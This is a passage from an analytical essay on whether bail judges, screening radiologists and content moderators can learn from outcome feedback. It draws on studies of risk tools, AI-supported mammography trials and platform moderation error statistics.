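Judges could also have drawn the wrong lesson from outcomes. Suppose a judge releases 100 white defendants, of whom 90 have a 5% risk of rearrest and 10 are borderline cases with a 30% risk. The judge also releases 100 Black defendants, of whom 50 have a 5% risk and 50 are borderline cases with a 20% risk. The judge has been stricter with Black defendants, releasing them only up to a 20% risk instead of 30%. But about 12 or 13 of the Black defendants will be rearrested, compared with 7 or 8 of the white defendants, so a judge who compared the totals would conclude that Black defendants deserve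 even stricter treatment. Similarly, when Arnold, Dobbie and Yang made a simple comparison of outcomes in the real data, it suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants. A monthly report that gave judges only the total rearrests for each group could make the bias worse.

Experience can also create bias. Yoresh and Zou (2026), in *The lifecycle of judicial bias*, studied judges in India's criminal courts, who decide guilt, not bail. Judges exposed to riots between Hindus and Muslims in their first five years of service went on to acquit defendants of their own religion 17.5% more often. Judges who worked alongside colleagues of other religions during those years showed no such effect. Working with biased colleagues made judges 3.2 percentage points less likely to acquit defendants of other religions, an effect that lasted more than a year. Judges experience much on the bench besides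 the results of their earlier decisions, so a link between experience and accuracy, whether positive or negative, is weak evidence about outcome feedback.

### Which errors feedback could correct

The studies agree most closely that judges make errors in ranking defendants by risk. The theory that judges treat every detention as a success doesn't explain this well, because it predicts too many detentions but not poor ranking. Fear of blame doesn't explain it well either. A judge who fears bad publicity has good reason to detain the most dangerous people first, yet the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city were more willing than the better ones to release people accused of violence. Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate also removes differences in general strictness, which fear of blame would mainly affect.

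Judges could use outcomes that courts already record to learn to rank defendants better. Based on override rates in the mid-Atlantic city, of every 1,000 defendants, judges detained about 100 whom the tool recommended releasing and released about 86 whom it recommended detaining. Courts record what happened to the 86, and defendants released against the tool's advice failed 14.8 percentage points more often than those released in line with it. Some of that difference is expected because the tool rated them as riskier. A judge given a list of these cases, including those that went well, could at least check which reasons for release had been good.

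An experiment with members of the public gives some reason to expect that feedback on outcomes would help judges. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend. They repeated an earlier study in which participants learned immediately whether each answer was right, and again found that people did about as well as an algorithm. In three other datasets the algorithms did better, and their lead was particularly large when participants received no immediate feedback. Participants faced no headlines or elections, so fear of blame cannot explain why they did worse without feedback. But they also had no courtroom experience and, unlike bail judges, could be told the right answer for every case.

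None of the studies of American judges separates the effects of missing feedback from those of incentives, because none changed what judges learned about outcomes while keeping the blame for failures the same. To separate them, a court would have to send randomly chosen judges regular reports on the people they had released, then compare their later decisions with those of their colleagues. This design would be closer to the trial of feedback to judges in Texas. Judges would still have to guess how the people they detained would have behaved if released, unless the reports also included estimates based on more lenient colleagues' cases.

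## Do radiologists learn enough from biopsies and missed cancers?

Radiologists who read screening mammograms get more outcome feedback than bail judges. But cancer is so rare in screening that even a radiologist who learned every outcome would need years to measure their accuracy, and decades to tell whether software was improving it.

### After the mammogram

After a biopsy, a pathologist can tell a radiologist whether a lesion was cancer and sometimes why it looked as it did. Tavakoli Taba and colleagues interviewed Australian breast radiologists, who said they learned a lot from meetings where they explain what made a lesion suspicious and a pathologist then shows them the tissue. Some practices hold these meetings weekly and others monthly. Attendance is voluntary, and some radiologists don't have time to go.

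A normal reading doesn't lead to a biopsy or a meeting, so a missed cancer has to be found some other way. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 interval cancers in patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers. Eight were found as lumps, nine on extra MRI scans for high-risk patients and one by chance on a chest scan. Half of the diagnoses came more than 239 days after the normal mammogram. Most women in a national programme don't have extra MRI scans, so their missed cancers would probably take longer to find.

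The result may then not reach the screening service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study, found that local databases can lack some interval cancers. The researchers had to add known cases to bring each service up to the rate in a national system. A radiologist is unlikely to hear about a cancer that is missing from their service's records.

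Feedback seems to be patchier in general radiology. The Australian radiologists said it is often unclear whether a report is correct, because they write it without any check against a tissue sample. One liked working in the screening programme partly because feedback and audit were compulsory there. Outside screening, a radiologist who reports a chest scan as clear may have to look up the patient's later records to find out what happened. The interviews don't show how often radiologists do this.

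### Thirty cancers a year

Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and 30 of those women (6 in every 1,000) have breast cancer. If the radiologist finds 24 of the cancers, their measured sensitivity is 80%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. A radiologist with that record might usually miss anywhere from one cancer in seventeen to one in three.

Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 250 cancers, or more than eight years of reading. Data from the most recent years would also be incomplete, because some missed cancers would not have surfaced yet. Australia's programme requires new readers to complete 2,000 supervised reads, which would include about 12 cancers at the same cancer rate.

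Many radiologists see far fewer cancers. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covered 271 American radiologists between 2003 and 2009. In its records, 136 of them had read no mammogram linked to a cancer. The records included an average of only about 2,300 mammograms per radiologist over the whole period, though some radiologists may have read others.

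One year's outcomes can still reveal a very weak reader. A reader with a true sensitivity of 80% would find 17 or fewer of 30 cancers only about 3 times in 1,000, so a service would have good reason to investigate such a result. But it could not use the same data to tell a reader with 75% sensitivity from one with 85%.

Individual missed cancers are also hard to learn from. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports a review of 46 interval cancers after screening with tomosynthesis, an X-ray technique that images the breast in thin layers. The reviewers classed 8 as clearly missed, 19 as showing only slight signs on the earlier images and 19 as not visible on them. By those proportions, only about one of the radiologist's six misses would be a clear mistake. Hindsight bias may also have led the reviewers to class too many cancers as clearly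 missed.

*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* points out that some of these tumours grow quickly and may not have been present at screening. A radiologist who received only a count of missed cancers might start recalling women for faint patterns unrelated to those cancers.

False alarms are far more common than missed cancers. Specificity in Lehman and colleagues' American data was about 91.5%, so a radiologist reading 5,000 mammograms would recall roughly 420 women without cancer. At the 98.5% specificity in the Swedish MASAI trial, the number would be about 75. If seeing false alarms were enough to make radiologists too reluctant to recall women, American radiologists should have recalled fewer women than Swedish ones. They recalled many more, which fits the view that incentives such as the fear of lawsuits can influence radiologists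 more than the false alarms they see. But the two countries also organise screening differently, and the American data are much older.

### Computer-aided detection from 1998 to 2015

Radiologists used an earlier generation of software, computer-aided detection, without being able to tell how well it worked. The software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether each one needs further tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for mammography in 1998. By 2001, radiologists used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Lehman and colleagues estimated the total cost at over $400 million a year.

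The early evidence came largely from laboratory tests on selected mammograms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer. With the software, the radiologists identified 42.1% of the cancers, compared with 32.2% without it. They also recalled 23.9% of the cases without cancer, compared with 16.9%.

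About a quarter of the women in the test had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Suppose a radiologist reads mammograms from 5,000 women in a year, and 10 of them have a hard-to-see cancer like those in the test. With the same changes, the radiologist would find one more cancer and recall about 350 more healthy women.

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of ordinary practice at 43 facilities, seven of which used computer-aided detection (CAD) software. According to AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, they linked the software to less accurate readings and found no difference in the detection of invasive cancer. Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* reports that the share of positive mammograms that proved to be cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2% and that biopsies rose by 19.7%. A 2011 follow-up, described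 in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, also found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity.

Critics could object that these were early years with the software, and that many facilities still used film. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied 625,625 digital mammograms, linked to cancer registries:

| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
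| Cancers detected per 1,000 women screened | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Sensitivity among the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The software did not improve accuracy on any of these measures. Its use was associated with more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, at 1.2 per 1,000 women compared with 0.9. The last row of the table is more worrying because it compares the same radiologists with and without the software. But it covers only a subgroup, and the software was not assigned at random, so Lehman and colleagues advise caution. In a commentary on the study (summarised in The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*), Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for the software.

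### Why radiologists did not notice sooner

If the software raises sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, it would find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Lehman and colleagues calculate that it would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for the same 1,000 women. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would dismiss at least 10,000 false marks and find about five cancers they would otherwise have missed.

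Those five would be memorable, since a biopsy would soon confirm each overlooked tumour that the software had marked. If the radiologist instead passed over a tumour because the software had not marked it, they might hear nothing for years. Einhorn and Hogarth describe false confidence arising in the same way, when people see their successes but not their failures.

Even with complete follow-up, a radiologist who reads a mammogram with the software would not learn what they would have decided without it. They could compare their results over many cases read each way, but they would need about 460 cancers read with the software and 460 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one among the 107 radiologists. At 30 cancers a year, that would take about 30 years.

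The extra false alarms in Fenton's study were visible within weeks, but they were also hard to interpret. Among 500 recalled women, a fall in the share with cancer from 4.1% to 3.2% means 16 cancers instead of about 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinics also had little financial reason to look closely, because Medicare paid them more for using the software.

Radiologists may still have learned to dismiss most of the marks. Specificity fell in the early studies but was the same with and without the software in Lehman and colleagues' later data. That would fit a theory that people quickly correct the errors they see, though changes in equipment could also explain it. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results, so practice did not make the software useful.

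### What an AI flag changes

Current software is better at recognising cancer, but its errors are just as hard to observe. Suppose it flags the 5% of examinations with the highest risk scores, or 250 of the 5,000 that a radiologist reads in a year. When both readers dismiss a flag, the woman returns to routine screening. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study, covers examinations in the top 5% that both radiologists had read as normal. It required two more negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up, to confirm that a woman had no cancer.

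A programme can get an answer sooner by testing some of these women. In the Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial, software estimated breast cancer risk from mammograms that radiologists had read as negative. Researchers then compared MRI with no MRI among 1,315 high-risk women. Over 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI had an interval cancer, an invasive cancer over 15 mm or cancer in the lymph nodes, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI (Hall, 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*).

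If the two groups were about the same size, those rates correspond to about 17 and 3 women. Most high-risk women had none of these outcomes, so radiologists would be wrong to treat every high score as a missed cancer. MRI can also detect tumours that a mammogram cannot show. When MRI finds a cancer, the radiologist learns that the woman was ill, but someone still has to re-examine the mammogram to decide whether radiologists can learn anything from it.

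A missing flag creates a different problem, because the radiologist may take it as reassurance. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader experiment by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to call visible lesions without calcium deposits abnormal if the software had not marked them. This is direct evidence of automation bias in mammography, but Lehman and colleagues also cite a reader study, using digital images from a large screening trial, in which the marks had no effect on radiologists. Both experiments tested the older software.

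Newer tools also leave many cancers unmarked. In the study of patients with earlier surgery or biopsy markers, the AI gave 8 of the 18 interval cancers a low score and marked the right place in only 3. It marked the wrong part of the breast in 7, and a radiologist who checked the mark and found nothing could be reassured. In the tomosynthesis review, the AI marked the right place in 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in 11. Neither study tested how radiologists responded to the marks.

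Radiologists can also overestimate how much an AI update has improved detection if they judge it by biopsies of the cancers found at screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the same model. The newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which screening had missed.

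### Losing the second reader

Double reading can help radiologists learn quickly about some of the cancers they miss. If one radiologist reads a mammogram as normal, a colleague disagrees and a biopsy then finds cancer, the first can learn about the mistake within weeks. With only one reader, the same cancer might go undetected for years. Double reading is particularly important in screening because, as one Australian radiologist explained, readers work alone in a cubicle and cannot ask a colleague about a difficult image as they would in private practice.

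MASAI kept the second reader only for examinations that the software gave its top score of 10. A programme could go further and have radiologists read only the examinations that software rates as high risk. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations in which Moshina and colleagues estimated that this plan could cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The study used past examinations, so it does not show how radiologists would behave under the plan.

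Radiologists might get more feedback on the cases they still read. If software selected 5,000 high-risk examinations from a group of about 16,700 women, and screening normally found 5 cancers per 1,000 women, the selected examinations would include about 81 cancers, compared with 25 in 5,000 unselected examinations. Radiologists could then measure their accuracy much sooner. But they would learn nothing from cancers in the examinations the software had set aside, because they never saw those images.

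*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the UK is testing whether software can replace the second reader of mammograms, in a trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites. Software that reads independently could preserve some useful disagreements if radiologists see its answer only after giving their own and later learn which answer was right.

### Software that declines to answer

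Software can reduce automation bias by withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 American clinicians who treat hospital patients. They had to decide which of three conditions was causing a patient's breathing failure and which treatments to give. Several doctors had reviewed the real patients' records to establish the correct diagnoses.

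Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction. For the other, the software hid its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. These are the results for the conditions on which the software was likely to mislead:

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
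| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians seem to have taken a missing prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not such a sign. Alternatively, the conditions for which they saw a prediction may have come to mind more easily.

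Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. This could mean that clinicians learn from experience how to interpret the absence of an alert, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

These clinicians were not radiologists and were answering an online survey, so the percentages may not apply to mammography. If the same pattern held there, software that left uncertain areas unmarked could reduce false alarms but cause more missed cancers, and a screening service would notice the drop in false alarms long before it noticed the missed cancers.

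### The final results of MASAI

MASAI tested software in routine screening and then waited for the missed cancers. It randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists, and followed them for two years. The table combines the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, with detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*:

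| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20% rise, and they narrowly did. AI support also reduced the amount of reading by 44%.

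The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. There were 1.4 more of those per 1,000 women and only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still have helped the women, since most were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. A few might never have caused harm, but finding them would still raise measured sensitivity.

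Even if the 12% reduction is real, it amounts to about one fewer interval cancer for every 5,000 women, a difference no radiologist could notice from their own cases. The trial also tested triage and marks together, so it doesn't show whether radiologists sometimes trusted the marks too much. Some could have missed cancers by doing so, while the software helped others find more.

The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* lists further limits, including that the trial used one type of mammography machine and one AI system in one country, and that most of the radiologists were experienced. Studies without random assignment have also found more cancers with AI, including two cited in the European paper that found increases of 17% and 18%. Changes in the women screened or in the radiologists reading the mammograms could explain part of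 these gains.

### Trials and registries in place of personal feedback

Pooled outcomes are better than personal feedback for deciding whether to use a tool. Lehman and colleagues linked records to learn what no radiologist could have learned alone. But their study appeared 17 years after the FDA approved the software, long after its use had become routine. Sweden had MASAI's results much sooner, although Lund University says many Swedish regions have already begun using AI.

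A good trial result also needs checking elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined studies of AI working alone and found an average AUC of 0.89, but estimates that it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new programme. A service that screened 50,000 women a year would have about 300 cancer cases, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points once the interval cancers had been recorded. It would have to repeat the check after a major software update.

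Pooled records could also help a radiologist decide how seriously to take a flag from the software. A programme could report how many women with a given score developed cancer after both readers had dismissed the flag. That figure would be more reliable than the radiologist's memory of a few cases, and nobody would have to trace each woman's result back to the person who read her mammogram.

To learn what a missed tumour looked like, a radiologist needs someone to send back the image, preferably with a reviewer's opinion on whether the cancer was visible at the time. An average doesn't provide that information. Such feedback could matter most for new radiologists. MASAI's readers were mostly experienced, whereas someone who trains under triage may read most examinations without a second reader from the start. The trial cannot show how well a radiologist trained this way will read mammograms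 ten years later.

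## Is there a correct answer for content moderators to learn?

A pathologist can tell a radiologist whether a woman recalled after screening has cancer. The nearest equivalent for a content moderator is a second person who reads the same post and the same rule. That person may have more experience or more time, but has no test to run. If these reviewers nearly always agree, a platform could give moderators the feedback they lack, but if they often disagree, it may have no correct answer to give.

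### From detection to audit

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law, requires large platforms to publish data on their moderation and lets users challenge decisions. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) and its other published accounts describe roughly this path for a post:

1. Software compares the post with text, images and videos that Facebook has already found to break its rules, and usually removes a match.
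2. An AI system assesses posts that match nothing. It may remove a post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or send it to a human reviewer. Users' reports also bring posts to reviewers.
3. The reviewer applies the policy, sometimes with help from tools that highlight slurs or define terms.
4. If Facebook removes the post, its author can usually appeal.
5. Auditors may later draw the removal in a sample and label the post again.

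In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of content in the EU, excluding adverts and Marketplace listings. Software made 19.3 million of those removals (81%). Nearly half of the removed content was spam. Software made 94% of the removals for adult nudity, but only 15% of those for bullying and 11% of those for violence and incitement. People still made most of the removals in these last two categories, where a post's meaning depends on who is speaking to whom.

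An appeal or an audit can show that the reviewer was wrong, but Meta does not mention telling the reviewer. An outside challenge takes longer. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles EU users' disputes with platforms, takes 65 days on average and sends its decision to the user and the platform. By then, a moderator who hears about the case may not remember it.

### What a quality score measures

Meta's main published measure of quality is precision, the share of its removals and other enforcement actions that were correct. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people relabel a sample of the affected content as violating or not violating. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree.

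This measures how well the original decision agrees with the auditors' reading of the policy, not whether the decision prevented harm. A post can break a rule without hurting anyone, or lead to an attack on someone without breaking any rule. A platform would also struggle to score its moderators on harm prevented, because a removed post, like a detained defendant, leaves no record of what would otherwise have happened.

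The auditors' interpretation can also change. Meta samples content to estimate how common violations are. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimate for adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributes the apparent increase to new reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the sample. The new labels may well be better, but a moderator whose decisions stayed the same could have received a different quality score from one quarter to the next.

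### Why successful appeals are a poor measure of error

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 1,000 of the removals are wrong. Authors whose posts broke no rule are more likely to appeal, and reviewers usually, but not always, reach the right decision on appeal. The numbers are invented:

| | Wrong removals | Right removals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
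| Authors who appeal | 200 (20%) | 180 (2%) | 380 |
| Removals reversed | 180 (90% of appeals) | 9 (5% of appeals) | 189 |

The true error rate is 10%, but half of the appeals succeed and the platform reverses 1.9% of its removals. A critic who cites the appeal success rate overstates the error rate fivefold, while a platform that cites the reversal rate understates it by about the same factor. The platform never restores another 820 posts that it wrongly removed.

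Both figures can also change while moderators make exactly the same mistakes. If the platform made appeals easier and 40% of wrongly treated authors appealed, 64% of appeals would succeed and the platform would reverse 3.7% of removals. The ease of appealing is at issue in the EU, where the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta does not give users a proper way to challenge decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

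A moderator responsible for 100 of these removals would have made about ten mistakes and could learn of about two from appeals. If the moderator assumed that decisions without feedback were correct, as people seemed to do in Elwin and colleagues' experiment, they would estimate their accuracy at 98% instead of 90%.

People whose harmful posts stay up have no reason to appeal, so a moderator who heard only about successful appeals would have a reason to remove fewer posts but no reason to remove more.

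### Published error rates and their denominators

In January 2025 Meta announced changes intended to allow more speech and reduce mistaken removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats an estimate that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding those made against large spam attacks. Meta was removing millions of items a day that month.

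Meta later began to publish global precision figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. On these figures, the share of wrong removals has fallen from 10–20% to 8–9%.

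But the early estimate may not cover the same kinds of removals as the later ones, and Meta changed its rules in between. The digital rights group SMEX argues that Meta's figures for early 2025 probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms, because the rule changes affected how Meta assesses violations such as hate speech. A platform can also raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations and leaving more of the others up.

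Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claims that mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% "on a weekly basis". This seems to refer to the number of mistakes, not the rate, and the number falls whenever a platform removes fewer posts, even if its reviewers are no more accurate.

The EU's standard reports offer some information about violations that software misses. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first set, which covers the second half of 2025. Facebook reported that its automated moderation had 100% accuracy, 96% precision and 52% sensitivity (the share of violations it catches).

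These three figures can all be true because violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of every million posts break a rule, and software catches 520 of them but wrongly removes 22 other posts. Its precision is 96%. It misses nearly half of the violations, but it makes only 502 errors in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 100%.

The reports are less useful for comparing platforms. YouTube reported a sensitivity of 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for adverts, a gap that may reflect how it counts more than how well its software works. TikTok's figures are also hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) claimed an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. For the second half, Social Media Today quotes the company as saying 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". In Trujillo and colleagues' data, 97.6% is TikTok's precision, while its accuracy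 is 91.8%.

Error rates measured from appeals are much higher. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users had appealed internally. In the first half of 2025, bodies outside the platforms overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

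One of those bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, ruled against the platforms in more than three-quarters of about 1,500 decisions in its first ten months, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). RTÉ reports that about two-thirds of those were default decisions, which the centre can make in the user's favour if the platform does not supply the content. A default decision therefore does not show that the platform's moderator was wrong.

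Defaults were even more common in the next report, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), where they made up 7,378 of the 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In the 2,907 cases where the centre saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time (52% for removed posts and 63% for posts left up). About half of these cases concerned alleged hate speech that a platform had left up. Campaign groups sent in many of them after looking for such posts, so the result is a poor guide to how often the centre would disagree with a platform about a typical post.

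The table shows how much the choice of denominator matters:

| Published figure | Share of what? |
|---|---|
| 10–20% may have been mistakes (Meta, December 2024) | Removals, leaving out large spam attacks |
| 8–9% wrong (Meta, first half of 2026) | Removals and other actions, estimated from a sample |
| Under 0.1% wrongly removed (Meta, third quarter of 2025) | Everything people posted |
| 48% missed (Facebook, second half of 2025) | Violations, for automated moderation in the EU |
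| 30% reversed (European Commission, two years) | Decisions that users appealed to the platform |
| 59% overturned (Appeals Centre Europe, year to March 2026) | Outside disputes in which the centre saw the content |
| 88% overturned (the same) | All of the centre's decisions, including defaults |

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review some of its decisions, adds little to these estimates. It hears few cases and chooses them largely for their difficulty and wider importance, so the share it reverses is not an error rate for ordinary moderation. The board has more influence through its policy advice than through its rulings on individual cases. Meta says it has committed to implementing, or exploring whether it can implement, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025.

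Meta's precision is the most relevant figure in the table for a moderator's removals, because it comes from a sample that could include decisions whether or not anyone disputed them. However, Meta is assessing its own work, and the figure depends on the auditors being right.

### How often moderators disagree

Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two moderators who each remove half the posts they see would agree on 50% of them by chance. If they agree on 80%, their agreement is 30 percentage points above chance out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.6.

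Moderators at Wykop.pl, a Polish website, come close to that level. Five of them assess each reported item independently, and the majority decides. *BAN-PL* (2023) found an average kappa of 0.59 and notes that it might have been expected to be higher, since the moderators had the same training and guidelines. In their daily work they also see a post's context, which may help them agree.

A written policy makes people more consistent. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic posts that Facebook had removed during the Palestine-Israel conflict. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's rules and 0.37 when they gave their own opinions. Considerable disagreement remained under the rules, even among people from the same culture.

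Volunteers moderate most of Reddit, a site made up of separate discussion communities. *Venire* (2024) describes two studies in which Reddit moderators reviewed old comments. The moderators disagreed with each other on 23% of the comments in one study and 13% in the other, and 26–28% of their judgements differed from the original decision.

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million actions taken by moderators over five years in 24 communities, most of them political or controversial. About one in seven actions belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators took conflicting actions on the same comment. Trolling, hate speech and harassment made up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones, while spam and formatting errors made up a smaller share.

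In many of these disputes, a person was correcting crude software. A bot acted first and a person last in 87% of the disputed sequences, although by another count in the paper, only 46% of disputed actions came from cases involving a bot. One bot removed a comment about keeping some body fat until spring because the commenter used the word "europoor" to describe themselves, and that word was on a list of racist terms. A person could reverse the removal without debating what racism is.

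Disputes between people are harder to interpret. Alipour and colleagues found that moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had served an average of 51 days longer than that colleague, and they see this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. But 51 days is a small difference among people who may have served for years, and senior moderators can overrule others because they have more authority, not only because they have better judgement. The one-in-seven figure could also understate disagreement, because a dispute appears in the logs only if a second moderator looks at the comment.

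Adding a tiebreaker to an audit cannot remove this kind of disagreement. Suppose 60% of qualified moderators would remove a particular post. Two auditors with a third to break ties would rule it a violation about 65% of the time, and two such teams working separately would reach opposite verdicts about 46% of the time. One team could mark a moderator wrong for a decision the other would have approved.

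### Learning to predict the final decision

Some would conclude that there is no correct answer against which moderators can calibrate their judgments. If the verdict on a post depends on which auditor checks it, feedback teaches moderators how the auditors judge posts, and retraining the auditors can change which answers count as correct. More feedback would then make moderators agree with each other more, and perhaps make them more confident, without making their decisions more accurate.

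The opposing view is that moderators do have a correct answer to learn, because their job is to apply a company's policy and the company can decide what that policy means. According to *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model for labelling content, companies generally write frontline policies as "black and white codes" that leave as little as possible to personal judgement. The policies also often include rules for when a moderator should pass a difficult post to someone else. If one team has the final word, moderators can learn to predict its decisions, just as a lawyer can learn to predict a court's.

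Such predictions can be well or badly calibrated even when a post has no true label. On the post that divides moderators 60 to 40, a moderator who is 65% sure that the audit will call it a violation has the right level of confidence, while one who is 95% sure is overconfident, whatever the audit decides. A platform could measure calibration by asking moderators how sure they are and comparing their answers with later audit results.

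How well this works depends on how easy it is to tell whether a post breaks the rule. Facebook removed a photographer's picture of a nude person even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require, which is easy to check. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the removal and Meta restored the picture. People can disagree more about what misleads the public. TikTok left up a video of a newsreader with an AI-generated voice describing Russian missile launches. The centre decided that the video broke TikTok's rule on AI-generated content because it used a trusted news source to mislead people about a matter of public importance, but TikTok had not removed it by mid-April 2026.

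In the second case, it is also unclear who has the final word. Appeals Centre Europe judges platforms by their own policies, but its decisions are not binding. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on posts reported by three campaign groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. A TikTok moderator who learned to predict the centre's decisions would sometimes be marked wrong at work.

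Kappas of 0.5 to 0.6 mean that people applying the same rules agree far more often than they would by chance, which suggests that there is something for moderators to learn. But the agreement is too low for a moderator to treat a single audit result as the truth. Feedback would be most useful for overlooked content and clear rules. When experienced moderators disagree about a post, the share of colleagues who would remove it is more informative than a verdict of right or wrong.

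This standard still doesn't measure whether moderation prevents harm. A moderator could predict every audit result correctly while enforcing a rule that protects nobody, and only research on the rule itself could reveal that.

### When language models apply the rules

In 2025 and 2026, platforms began to give more of this work to large language models. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes moving to "AI-first enforcement" wherever a new system consistently outperforms the company's existing methods in tests. People will still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the most complex decisions, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts.

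TikTok has also reduced the number of human moderators covering the EU, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). In the first half of 2026, automated systems made 94.1% of TikTok's removals without human review.

Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying the model. It reports that, in early tests, AI found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These results depend on who decided what counted as a mistake, which Meta does not explain. If a model is scored on its agreement with experts, it can beat ordinary reviewers but can never appear better than the experts, even when the experts are wrong.

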